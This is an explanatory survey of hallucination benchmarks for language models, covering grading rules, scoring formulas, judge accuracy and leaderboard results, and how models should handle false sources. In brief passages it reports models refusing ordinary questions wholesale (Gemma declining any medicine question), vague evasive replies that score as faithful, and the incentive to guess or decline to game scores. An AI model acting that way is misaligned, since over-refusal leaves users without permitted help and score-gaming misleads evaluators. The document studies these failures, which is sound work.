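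Many replies don't fit these grades well. Haas and colleagues looked for such replies by having the judge grade each one ten times at a higher randomness setting, then reading those whose grades varied most. One question asked how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The answer key had 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Another asked how long a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The answer key had seven years, but the model replied that the show never gives an exact figure, which could count as either a wrong answer or a refusal. The new instructions settle more such cases than the old ones did, but another team could reasonably grade them differently.

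For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues add a fourth grade for uncertain judgments and average three grades per reply. Their judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also drafted the reference answers, and Gemini models took the first two places. Bias toward Gemini probably doesn't explain this result, since humans had verified the answers and a panel of judges that included models from OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking.

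AA-Omniscience has a grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the key gives 24.8. The model first reads an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The original instructions to the judge were slightly inconsistent, since they required numbers to be right to the last significant figure but accepted 1.75 meters for a man whose height the key gave as 1.73. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including this one, and reported that scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust.

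### Turning grades into a score

Let c be the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partly correct and a declined, with N as the total. The main measures are:

accuracy = c / N

attempted accuracy = c / (c + i)

F-score = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

SimpleQA's main measure is the F-score, which Haas and colleagues kept. It is a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of its two parts is low. The last two measures come from Jackson and colleagues. As an example, suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and give no partly correct answers.

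| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 10, 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Attempted accuracy | 50/80 = 62.5% | 40/50 = 80% |
| F-score | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Omniscience Index | 50 − 30 = 20 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/50 = 60% | 10/60 = 16.7% |

Model A has the higher F-score and model B the higher Index, although both measures use the same grades. The two measures penalize wrong answers differently. Under plain accuracy, any guess is worth making. Under the Index, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Under the F-score, the threshold is half the model's current F-score, so model A would gain by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeded about 28%.

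Neither threshold is right for everyone. The Index suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. Someone at a pub quiz should accept a lower threshold, and a pharmacist should insist on a much higher one. Jackson and colleagues mention that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer, in which case models A and B would tie at 35.

A model that declined every question would score 0 on the Index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 when the Index launched in November 2025. No real model did this, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

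The ranking of real models can also depend on the scoring method, as it does for A and B. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 answered almost every question and got 39.8% right and 59.5% wrong. Claude Opus 4 declined most questions and got 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong. GPT-4.1 had the higher F-score, 39.9 to 28.3. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right, as the Index does, would put Claude Opus 4 ahead, with about +3 to GPT-4.1's −20.

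Cheng and colleagues rank models on FACTS Parametric by accuracy, which puts OpenAI's o3 (57.0%) ahead of GPT-5 (55.7%). But o3 declined only 1.9% of questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 gave wrong answers to roughly 41% and GPT-5 to roughly 31%. For most purposes GPT-5's record is better, and the F-score, which Cheng and colleagues also report, puts it first.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. Model A's 60% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a false one 60% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. Only 30% of all its replies were false. The rate can also rise as a model improves. If model B correctly answered 40 of the 50 questions it had declined, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 16.7% to 50%, though it gave no more false answers.

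Other benchmarks use "hallucination rate" for a different fraction, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, which would give model A 37.5% and model B 20%.

A model could do well on all these measures by declining exactly those questions it would get wrong. Yona and colleagues explain that this is hard because even well-calibrated confidence may not separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers given 60% confidence are right. A model that assigned 60% to every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but would have no basis for declining one question instead of another.

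A model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The usual measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Luck alone gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues found values between about 0.70 and 0.85 in studies of realistic factual questions. Their simulation described earlier, in which a model lost about half of its right answers by declining more often, assumed 0.71. At 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its right answers for the same cut in errors, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

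### Current scores

Artificial Analysis now runs version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, introduced in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy. It also fixed faulty questions and added new ones. The Index is now called the Net Score, and GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

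Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or partly answers about 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, is therefore about 57%.

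Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. They can therefore have answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share or less. But no Gemini model has one of the top three Net Scores, and the third-highest is 64, so these versions answer no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Users who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may well prefer Gemini 4, but others may prefer Fable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, so a low rate is no evidence of knowledge.

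Scores on the original version rose quickly. The best score at launch was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. During 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and a later version of its leaderboard had GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 43. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67%, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong. The new version is harder for most models, so Fable 5.2's figure of 12% is unlikely to be the result of easier questions.

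As models improve, errors in the answer key matter more. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the automatically generated answers in HalluLens and found 97.2% of them correct. With a key that accurate, a model that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on nearly 3% of them. This hardly mattered when the best models missed half the questions, but it could account for a noticeable share of the apparent errors of a model that misses 12%.

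These scores also measure a chatbot working from memory. When Haas and colleagues gave models a search tool, the models answered SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly. An assistant with a search tool will make far fewer factual errors on such questions than its score suggests, provided it decides to search and reads the results correctly.

### Questions about things that do not exist

HalluLens has three tests of what a model learned in training. One, PreciseWikiQA, is another short-answer test, but its questions change with each run, so there is no fixed set that could leak into training data. A model writes 5,000 new questions each time from Wikipedia pages spread evenly over ten levels of prominence, which is estimated from how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links. Although the questions change, results varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

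Bang and colleagues assume that every model was trained on Wikipedia, so they count declining to answer as a fault, which they call a false refusal. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's models in the test, refused 57% of the questions and got 27% of its attempts wrong. GPT-4o refused only 4% and got 45% of its attempts wrong, but it answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with 32% for Llama. These models date from 2024, but Fable and Gemini 4 now present the same choice between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

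In the second test, NonExistentRefusal, every question is about something that does not exist, so the only right response is to refuse. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by recombining parts of real names, and checked large databases to make sure none was already in use. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and used a web search to remove any that were real. The measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of replies in which the model treats the thing as real.

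GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products as real. Mistral 7B, a small model, accepted 95% and 78%, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted only 11% and 2%. In one reply, a Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The reply was still wrong despite this caveat, because the plant does not exist.

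A model that is more willing to answer can do better on one of these tests and worse on the other. Llama 3.3 70B refused 20% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 52% for its predecessor of the same size, and answered more of them correctly. But it also accepted nonexistent things as real more often, 41% of the time on average compared with 24%. An evaluator who ran only one of the tests would miss either the improvement or the decline.

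A low false acceptance rate can also be misleading. Google's Gemma models refused every question about invented medicines, but they refuse to discuss any medicine, so they had not recognized that the names were false. The web search is also weaker evidence than the databases, because a small bookstore can exist without appearing in search results.

### Checking long replies claim by claim

People mostly ask chatbots for text longer than a name or a date. A biography may contain forty claims, and an answer key can't list every claim a chatbot might make. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work follows. It splits the reply into atomic claims, looks for evidence on each and reports the reply's precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

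Precision alone rewards a model for writing very little. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, therefore added a measure of recall to their checker, SAFE, which looks for evidence with a search engine. They chose a number K of true claims that a reader might reasonably want. For S supported claims out of T in the reply, the measures are:

precision = S / T

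recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1 at K = the harmonic mean of the two

When K is 32, a reply with only three claims, all true, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 9%, so its F1 is 17%. A reply with 16 supported claims out of 20 has an F1 of 62%. A reply with 40 supported claims out of 60 has an F1 of 80%, even though it contains 20 unsupported claims and the 20-claim reply has only four. The measure can therefore favor a long reply with many errors over a short one with few, and how strongly it does so depends on K.

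LongWiki, the third HalluLens test, applies this method to 250 requests, such as one to describe how Cyclone Bejisa affected the island of Réunion. Llama 3.1 405B splits each reply into claims. A search program then picks the five Wikipedia passages most similar to each claim, and Llama decides whether they support it. Bang and colleagues deliberately left out the rest of the web because they define hallucination as a conflict with the training data. SAFE's live search results are better for finding factual errors.

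Of the 13 models tested, GPT-4o had the highest precision, 71%, so nearly three in ten of its claims lacked support in the passages the checker found. Some of those claims may have been true, because the evidence could have been on a different page. Claude 3 Haiku was more precise than the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% against 57%, but its replies contained fewer supported claims. Both had an F1 of 58.5%, so this average, like the short-answer scores, hides a difference that a user would notice.

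Each step can introduce errors. Bang and colleagues illustrate the splitting with a sentence that says the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design, but smaller and on a white background, also in a square shape. They split it into three claims, about the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape. These claims omit the size comparison, so a mistake in it would go unnoticed. The method also weights all claims equally, so a wrong dose in a medical answer would count no more than a wrong publication year.

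A newer test, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), works in the opposite direction, starting with known facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things (Robin Williams, place of birth, Chicago). The model must write an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A small language model first checks whether the model declined to answer. If it didn't, a program compares the reply with the subject's Wikipedia description to catch replies about the wrong person or thing. For the remaining replies, one model tests whether the reply entails each of the three facts, and larger models take over when it finds no entailment.

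The comparison with Wikipedia agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, and the fact check 88%. That is high enough to compare models over many questions, but not to trust the verdict on a single reply. An abstention earns one point, a reply about the wrong thing earns none, and any other reply earns a point for each of the three facts it states correctly. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining only when the model gets more than one of the three facts right. Robertson and colleagues also estimate each question's difficulty from the fame of its subject and the kinds of fact requested, and adjust accuracy to match.

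This approach avoids the open-ended search for evidence, because the evaluator already has the facts. It also catches omissions, which checking a reply's own claims can't do. However, it leaves most of the reply unchecked. An overview of Robin Williams that gives his occupation, birthplace and children correctly still earns all three points if it also credits him with a film he never made.

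## How faithfulness errors are measured

A faithfulness test checks a model's reply against a supplied document, so it needs no answer key. The evaluator gives the model the document and asks for a summary or an answer, splits the reply into atomic claims, decides whether the document entails each one, and combines the verdicts into a score. The method of combining verdicts can affect the score as much as the choice of model does.

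### Grading a four-claim summary

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize this source: "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest in 1953. They belonged to a British expedition. John Hunt led it." The chatbot writes: "Hillary, a New Zealander, and Tenzing reached the summit of Everest in 1955 as members of a British expedition led by John Hunt."

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
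| Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit in 1955 | Contradicted: the source gives 1953 |
| They belonged to a British expedition | Supported |
| John Hunt led the expedition | Supported |
| Hillary was a New Zealander | Not in the source, but true |

A strict rule counts every claim the source does not support as an error, so the error rate is 2/4, or 50%. A lenient rule does not count true additions, so the rate is 1/4, or 25%. The strict rule fits the definition of a faithfulness error better. It is also easier to apply, because under the lenient rule the grader has to know or look up Hillary's nationality to accept the fourth claim.

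The rate also depends on how the evaluator splits the summary into claims. If "they reached the summit" and "they did so in 1955" are counted separately, there are five claims and the strict rate drops to 40%.

Many tests avoid that problem by grading whole replies and failing any reply with at least one bad claim. Agnimo and colleagues scored the annotated answers in RAGTruth this way. The Everest summary fails under both the strict rule and the lenient one. With the year corrected, it would pass the lenient rule but still fail the strict one.

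Grading whole replies penalizes length. If each claim has an independent chance e of being unfaithful, a reply with n claims fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of error, and a single error fails the whole reply, a ten-claim reply fails 18% of the time and a forty-claim reply 55%. A model can therefore improve its score by writing less.

FaithBench shows how much the choice of rule matters with real summaries. Bao and colleagues had annotators mark each suspect passage as unwanted, benign (unsupported but acceptable to a reader) or questionable (people might reasonably disagree), and gave each summary its worst label. Three of the ten models they compared had these shares of failed summaries:

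| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

GPT-4o has the lowest rate under the lenient rule and GPT-3.5 Turbo under the strict one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh under the strict rule, because about a fifth of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. These rates are high because FaithBench contains only difficult cases.

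### From word overlap to trained detectors

The oldest automatic measures count shared words. One of them, Rouge-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts. Such a measure barely penalizes the error in the Everest summary. "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest in 1955" matches 11 of the 12 words in the source's first sentence, but the year is wrong. "The pair got to the top of Everest in 1953" is accurate, but only half its words match.

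Trained detectors test for entailment instead. They are fairly small networks trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first supports the second. The best known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. HHEM takes a source and a summary and returns a score between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 count as hallucinations. One open version has only 110 million parameters, so it can grade thousands of summaries with little compute. A model judge, such as GPT-4o, performs the same test without special training.

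Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared all three approaches. They scored replies from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and separately checked several graders against human labels on five sets of existing replies. GPT-4's judgments agreed best with the human labels, averaging 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives between 0.50 and 0.56. A detector called Critic scored 0.74 to 0.83 on conversations like those in its training data, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two other sets, which is no better than guessing. A trained detector may therefore fail on an unfamiliar kind of text without any sign of the failure in its output.

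On two of the five sets, two graders labeled every reply a hallucination, which explains why the paper's subtitle calls hallucination detection a "mirage". Most replies in those sets did contain hallucinations, so the graders' labels matched people's much of the time without separating the replies that had hallucinations from those that didn't. The graders also gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinate less. Only the scores assigned by GPT-4 improved consistently with model size on both question sets used for this comparison. A developer's conclusion about the same replies could therefore depend on the choice of grader.

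### How far graders agree with people

Detectors got their worst published results on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 58%. HHEM-2.1 scored 56%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45%.

The low scores are partly a result of how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries, so they don't mean that detectors are useless on ordinary ones. The team ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and an open version of HHEM, over a large pool and kept the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most often. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, at most three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such cases cannot exceed 60%. The selection therefore lowered the scores of these five detectors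 in particular.

People find these cases hard as well. In a study by Bao and colleagues, eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled 660 summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.75 for clearly good and clearly bad summaries alone, but 0.58 when questionable ones formed a third class. Both figures date from after the annotators had met to discuss their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Disagreement among people limits how closely any automatic grader can match their labels.

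*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested more graders on FaithBench and three other collections of human-labeled summaries. It left out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases, so its FaithBench figures are higher. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Grader | Average of four collections | FaithBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
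| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger detector, whole summary | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge, whole summary | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge, whole summary | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini | – | 84.0% |

Splitting summaries into claims greatly improved HHEM's performance on FaithBench but barely improved it on average. Language models used as judges scored higher than HHEM overall, though none reached 80%.

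The last row is Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge. Before grading a summary, the judge reads up to nine other summaries of the same article, along with human annotations that mark their hallucinations. The same judge scores 68.8% without the annotations and 84.0% with them. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it can rank chatbots on a fixed test but cannot check an answer about a contract that a user has just uploaded.

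Even 84% leaves plenty of room for a misleading error rate. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 bad summaries (81.3%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 good ones (13.3%). If a model's true error rate is p, a judge with that record will on average report

0.813p + 0.133(1 − p).

The judge would flag about 17% of replies from a model that is unfaithful 5% of the time, and about 20% from one that is unfaithful 10% of the time. It would rank the two models correctly, but both rates are far too high, and the gap between them shrinks from five points to just over three. The judge would presumably raise fewer false alarms on easier articles, but whenever most replies are faithful, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

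Different judges also report different rates for the same replies. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade 511 replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3-mini found 52 hallucinated replies, Gemini 2.0 Flash itself found 31, and Llama 4 Maverick found 71. Yet all three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models, and they disagreed only about first place, with o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each ranking the other ahead of itself. Rankings usually vary less between judges than rates do, but a weak grader can still get them wrong. In a comparison of ten models, Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs differently from the human annotators, compared with six for FaithJudge.

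Newer judges do very well on some narrower tasks. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models about his own life, then tested whether other models could spot the known errors in the replies. The best judges reached an F1 of 0.93. But these were factual errors about one man's biography, and it is harder to decide whether a long legal document supports a paraphrase. The judges' results in Google's document test, described below, show how much harder it is.

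### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has run a public ranking of models by faithfulness since 2023. The original version used about 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words, and by 2025 the top models had similar scores. Vectara launched a replacement late that year with over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sports. About half of the articles are complex, such as an extract from a chip manual.

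Each model receives an article and an instruction to summarize it in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information given and without inferring anything. HHEM then grades the summary as a whole. The ban on inference makes the task stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness.

In Vectara's launch results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles. Some of that increase may occur because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

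Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declined to summarize. Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate, the share of articles it did summarize, and leaves models with an answer rate below 95% out of its chart of the best 25. This deals with outright refusals, but a vague summary that makes almost no claims still counts as a success.

The percentages should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the leaderboard ends by recommending both, so it benefits when leading models look unreliable. To their credit, Vectara's researchers also co-wrote the papers that exposed HHEM's weaknesses. Second, the announcement gives no figure for HHEM's agreement with people on the new, longer articles. Because the articles are secret, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check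 the verdicts either.

### FACTS Grounding and evasive replies

FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's FACTS benchmark that supplies a document, uses more varied requests. People wrote the prompts, and each includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a question that needs a long answer, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one, the user supplies a study of pregnancy after age 40 and asks for a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complication. The writers avoided requests that require mathematics, creativity or expert knowledge, so that a failure would reflect poor use of the document.

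Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade every reply separately. A reply fails if any informative claim lacks support in the prompt, and the score averages the two judges' results. Using judges from two companies reduces the risk of bias toward a judge's own model family.

If replies were judged only on faithfulness, a model could score well by being vague. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, when the financial report lists the reasons. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully faithful but useless. The same two judges therefore also decide whether each reply adequately answers the request. Replies that don't are counted as inaccurate, however faithful they are. This prevents vague replies from scoring well, but it also means that a low published score can indicate either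 that a model invents things or that it evades questions.

Changing the judges affected scores more than a year of model progress did. The top model scored 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of its benchmark. The second version uses the same prompts but has new judges with slightly different instructions, and its top score in December 2025 was 74.2%.

The new judges were the best of those that Cheng and colleagues tried, and they still agree only moderately with people. The team compared them with human ratings of 320 replies. The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

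| Judge | Unfaithful replies caught | Faithful replies wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

The human raters had passed more than half of the replies that either judge failed. If the judges wrongly failed every model's replies at the same rate as these 320, a model that was always faithful to its document would score only about 78%. That assumption is rough, since clearer replies should cause fewer false alarms. But a score of 70% on this test does not mean that 30% of a model's replies misreport their source.

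### Two abilities that come apart

Google runs FACTS Search alongside Grounding and FACTS Parametric, which tests memory. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine, and a judge compares its final answer with an answer key. FACTS Search therefore tests factual accuracy, because a model that misreads a page but still reaches the right answer is marked correct.

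Cheng and colleagues published these percentages in December 2025. Most have a margin of error of about two points, and the margin for images is about three and a half.

| Model | Document (Grounding) | Memory (Parametric) | Search | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
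| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 41.8 | 49.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 31.1 | 49.1 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 46.5 |
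| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 | 45.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 66.3 | 28.6 | 42.8 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 66.2 | 34.5 | 37.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 17.7 | 36.0 |

By March 2026 newer models had taken the lead. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluations, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first on Grounding (documents) with 76.17%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Parametric (memory) with 78.93% and on Search with 85.56%.

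Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 have almost the same average score, 51.3 and 52.0, but opposite strengths. Claude scored 26 points higher than o3 on documents and about 26 points lower on memory. It answered more than half of the memory questions wrongly and declined only 14%, so caution does not explain its low score on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on documents, but Flash answered fewer than half as many memory questions correctly.

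The pattern holds across the table. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the 15 models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The correlation is about 0.28 between the document and memory scores, and about 0.04 between the document and search scores. Fifteen models from four companies are a small sample, and the document scores reflect the judges' mistakes and deductions for evasive replies. Even so, a developer could not have used these memory or search scores to predict how faithfully a model would report a document.

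The 31.5-point difference between Claude 4.5 Opus's document score and its memory score is meaningless, because each score depends on how hard the test's questions are. If Google doubled the length of the memory test by adding questions that every model answered correctly, Claude's memory score would rise from 30.6 to 65.3, above its document score of 62.1, although the model had not changed. The tests also grade different units. A memory question requires one fact, while a document answer can make thirty claims and fail because one is bad. For the same reasons, the table can't show whether factual errors or faithfulness errors are more common.

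Comparisons within a column are safer because every model answered the same questions and was scored by the same judges. Adding the easy questions would raise o3's memory score to 78.6, so o3 would still be ahead of Claude on memory and behind it on documents.

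## What a chatbot should do when its source is wrong

When a source is false, the faithful reply differs from the true one. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. The user asks for the location according to the document, so "Mars" is the right reply even though the Games were in Paris. If the user had asked only where the Games took place, the right answer would be unclear. Bang and colleagues leave that choice to the application's developer, who must decide whether following the instruction or getting the fact right matters more for that application.

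Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where the source gives one answer and the model's parametric knowledge gives another. The source is sometimes right. For example, an article about Pope Leo XIV conflicts with what a model learned if it was trained while Francis was pope. A model that has only the article and its parameters may detect the disagreement, but it has no third source to check.

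### Three policies

The simplest policy is to follow the source. The user or developer chose the text, and it is often newer than the training data or covers private matters that the model never saw. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, argue that this matters most in health, law and finance, where a model's memory may offer a plausible answer that conflicts with the case at hand. Their example is also about the Olympics, but in theirs the source correctly gives Paris 2024 and the model's memory gives Tokyo. Their method changes the scores from which the software picks each token:

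new score = old score + bonus, if the token appears in the relevant part of the source.

All other scores stay the same. In one version, the bonus grows with how much the source changes the model's predictions. The formula doesn't depend on whether the source is true, so it would promote "Mars" as readily as "Paris". If a medical leaflet misprints a dose, following it could hurt someone.

The second policy is to follow the truth. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) argues that a model should weigh a retrieved page against what it knows instead of repeating the page blindly. A prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) turns this into a rule. The model answers from memory, then reads the text, and if the two disagree, it must treat the text as "likely wrong" and keep its own answer. But a model can only check the text against its memory, so under this prompt, a model with outdated training would still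 answer "Francis" after reading a correct article about Pope Leo XIV.

The third policy is to report what the source contains and flag the conflict: "The document places the 2024 Games on Mars, but they took place in Paris." This reply is both faithful and true, because the document does make that claim. It also lets the user decide which claim to believe, and the user may know where the document came from. The policy works badly with fiction, where users don't want every invented detail corrected. It can also cast doubt on a correct source when the model's memory is out of date.

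How far to trust a source in a conflict depends on the reliability of both sides. Suppose the source is right with probability s and the model's memory with probability m, independently, and that two wrong answers never coincide. Then

chance that the source is right, given a conflict = s(1 − m) / (1 − sm).

When a reference work that is right 95% of the time disagrees with a model's memory that is right 80% of the time, the reference work has a 79% chance of being right, so the model should usually follow it. The chance falls to 7% when the source is an anonymous web page that is right 60% of the time and the disagreement is over a famous fact that the model gets right 95% of the time. Neither "follow the source" nor "follow your memory" handles both cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) likewise argues that knowledge conflicts need a prior (an estimate made in advance) rather than a rule.

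### Five cases

The table applies the three policies to five requests.

| Request | Follow the source | Follow the truth | Report and flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a false article | Accurate summary that passes on the false claim | Summary that hides what the article claims | Accurate summary with a warning |
| Where does Sherlock Holmes live in the novel? | 221B Baker Street | Nowhere, because he is fictional | The address and a needless note |
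| How much leave does the company rulebook allow? | The company's figure | Possibly the figure usual elsewhere | The company's figure and, as a rule, a needless note |
| What dose does a misprinted leaflet recommend? | A dangerous dose | The right dose, if the model knows it | The printed dose and advice to check it |
| A question with a mistaken premise | Advice built on the mistake | A correction | A correction, perhaps followed by the advice anyway |

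The novel and the rulebook are easy cases because the text makes its own claims true. If the rulebook grants 31 days of leave, employees have 31 days, whatever other companies offer. Flagging a possible error is useful only where the rulebook makes a claim about something outside the company, such as what the law requires.

A summary should report what the article says, so a chatbot should never silently correct the article's errors. Whether it should warn about them depends on the reader. A fact-checker cataloging false articles doesn't need a warning, but someone deciding whether to take a vaccine does.

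*ClashEval* contains a case close to the misprinted leaflet. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference page gives 30 mg, but the model answered 20 from memory. When they changed the page to 300 mg, the model rejected it and answered 20, which was also wrong. When they changed it to 45 mg, the model answered 45. A warning to check the dose would have been right both times and would not have required the correct figure. But a model that flagged every conflict would also have cast doubt on the correct page, because 30 differs from 20.

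When a question rests on a mistaken premise, the false text comes from the user. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 Reddit forum questions that a clinician had answered by correcting the patient's assumption instead of responding to the question as asked, and tested models on 100 of them. GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its replies but went along with a false assumption in 73%, so at least 61% did both. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected at least one in 78% of its replies and went along with one in 60%.

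In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from a red toe. She needs to be examined at once, because infections in diabetic feet can spread quickly. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Even when given a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 went along with them in 60% of cases and Claude in 33%.

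### How often models follow a false text

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that in 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to keep their remembered answers. Xie and colleagues later found that models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

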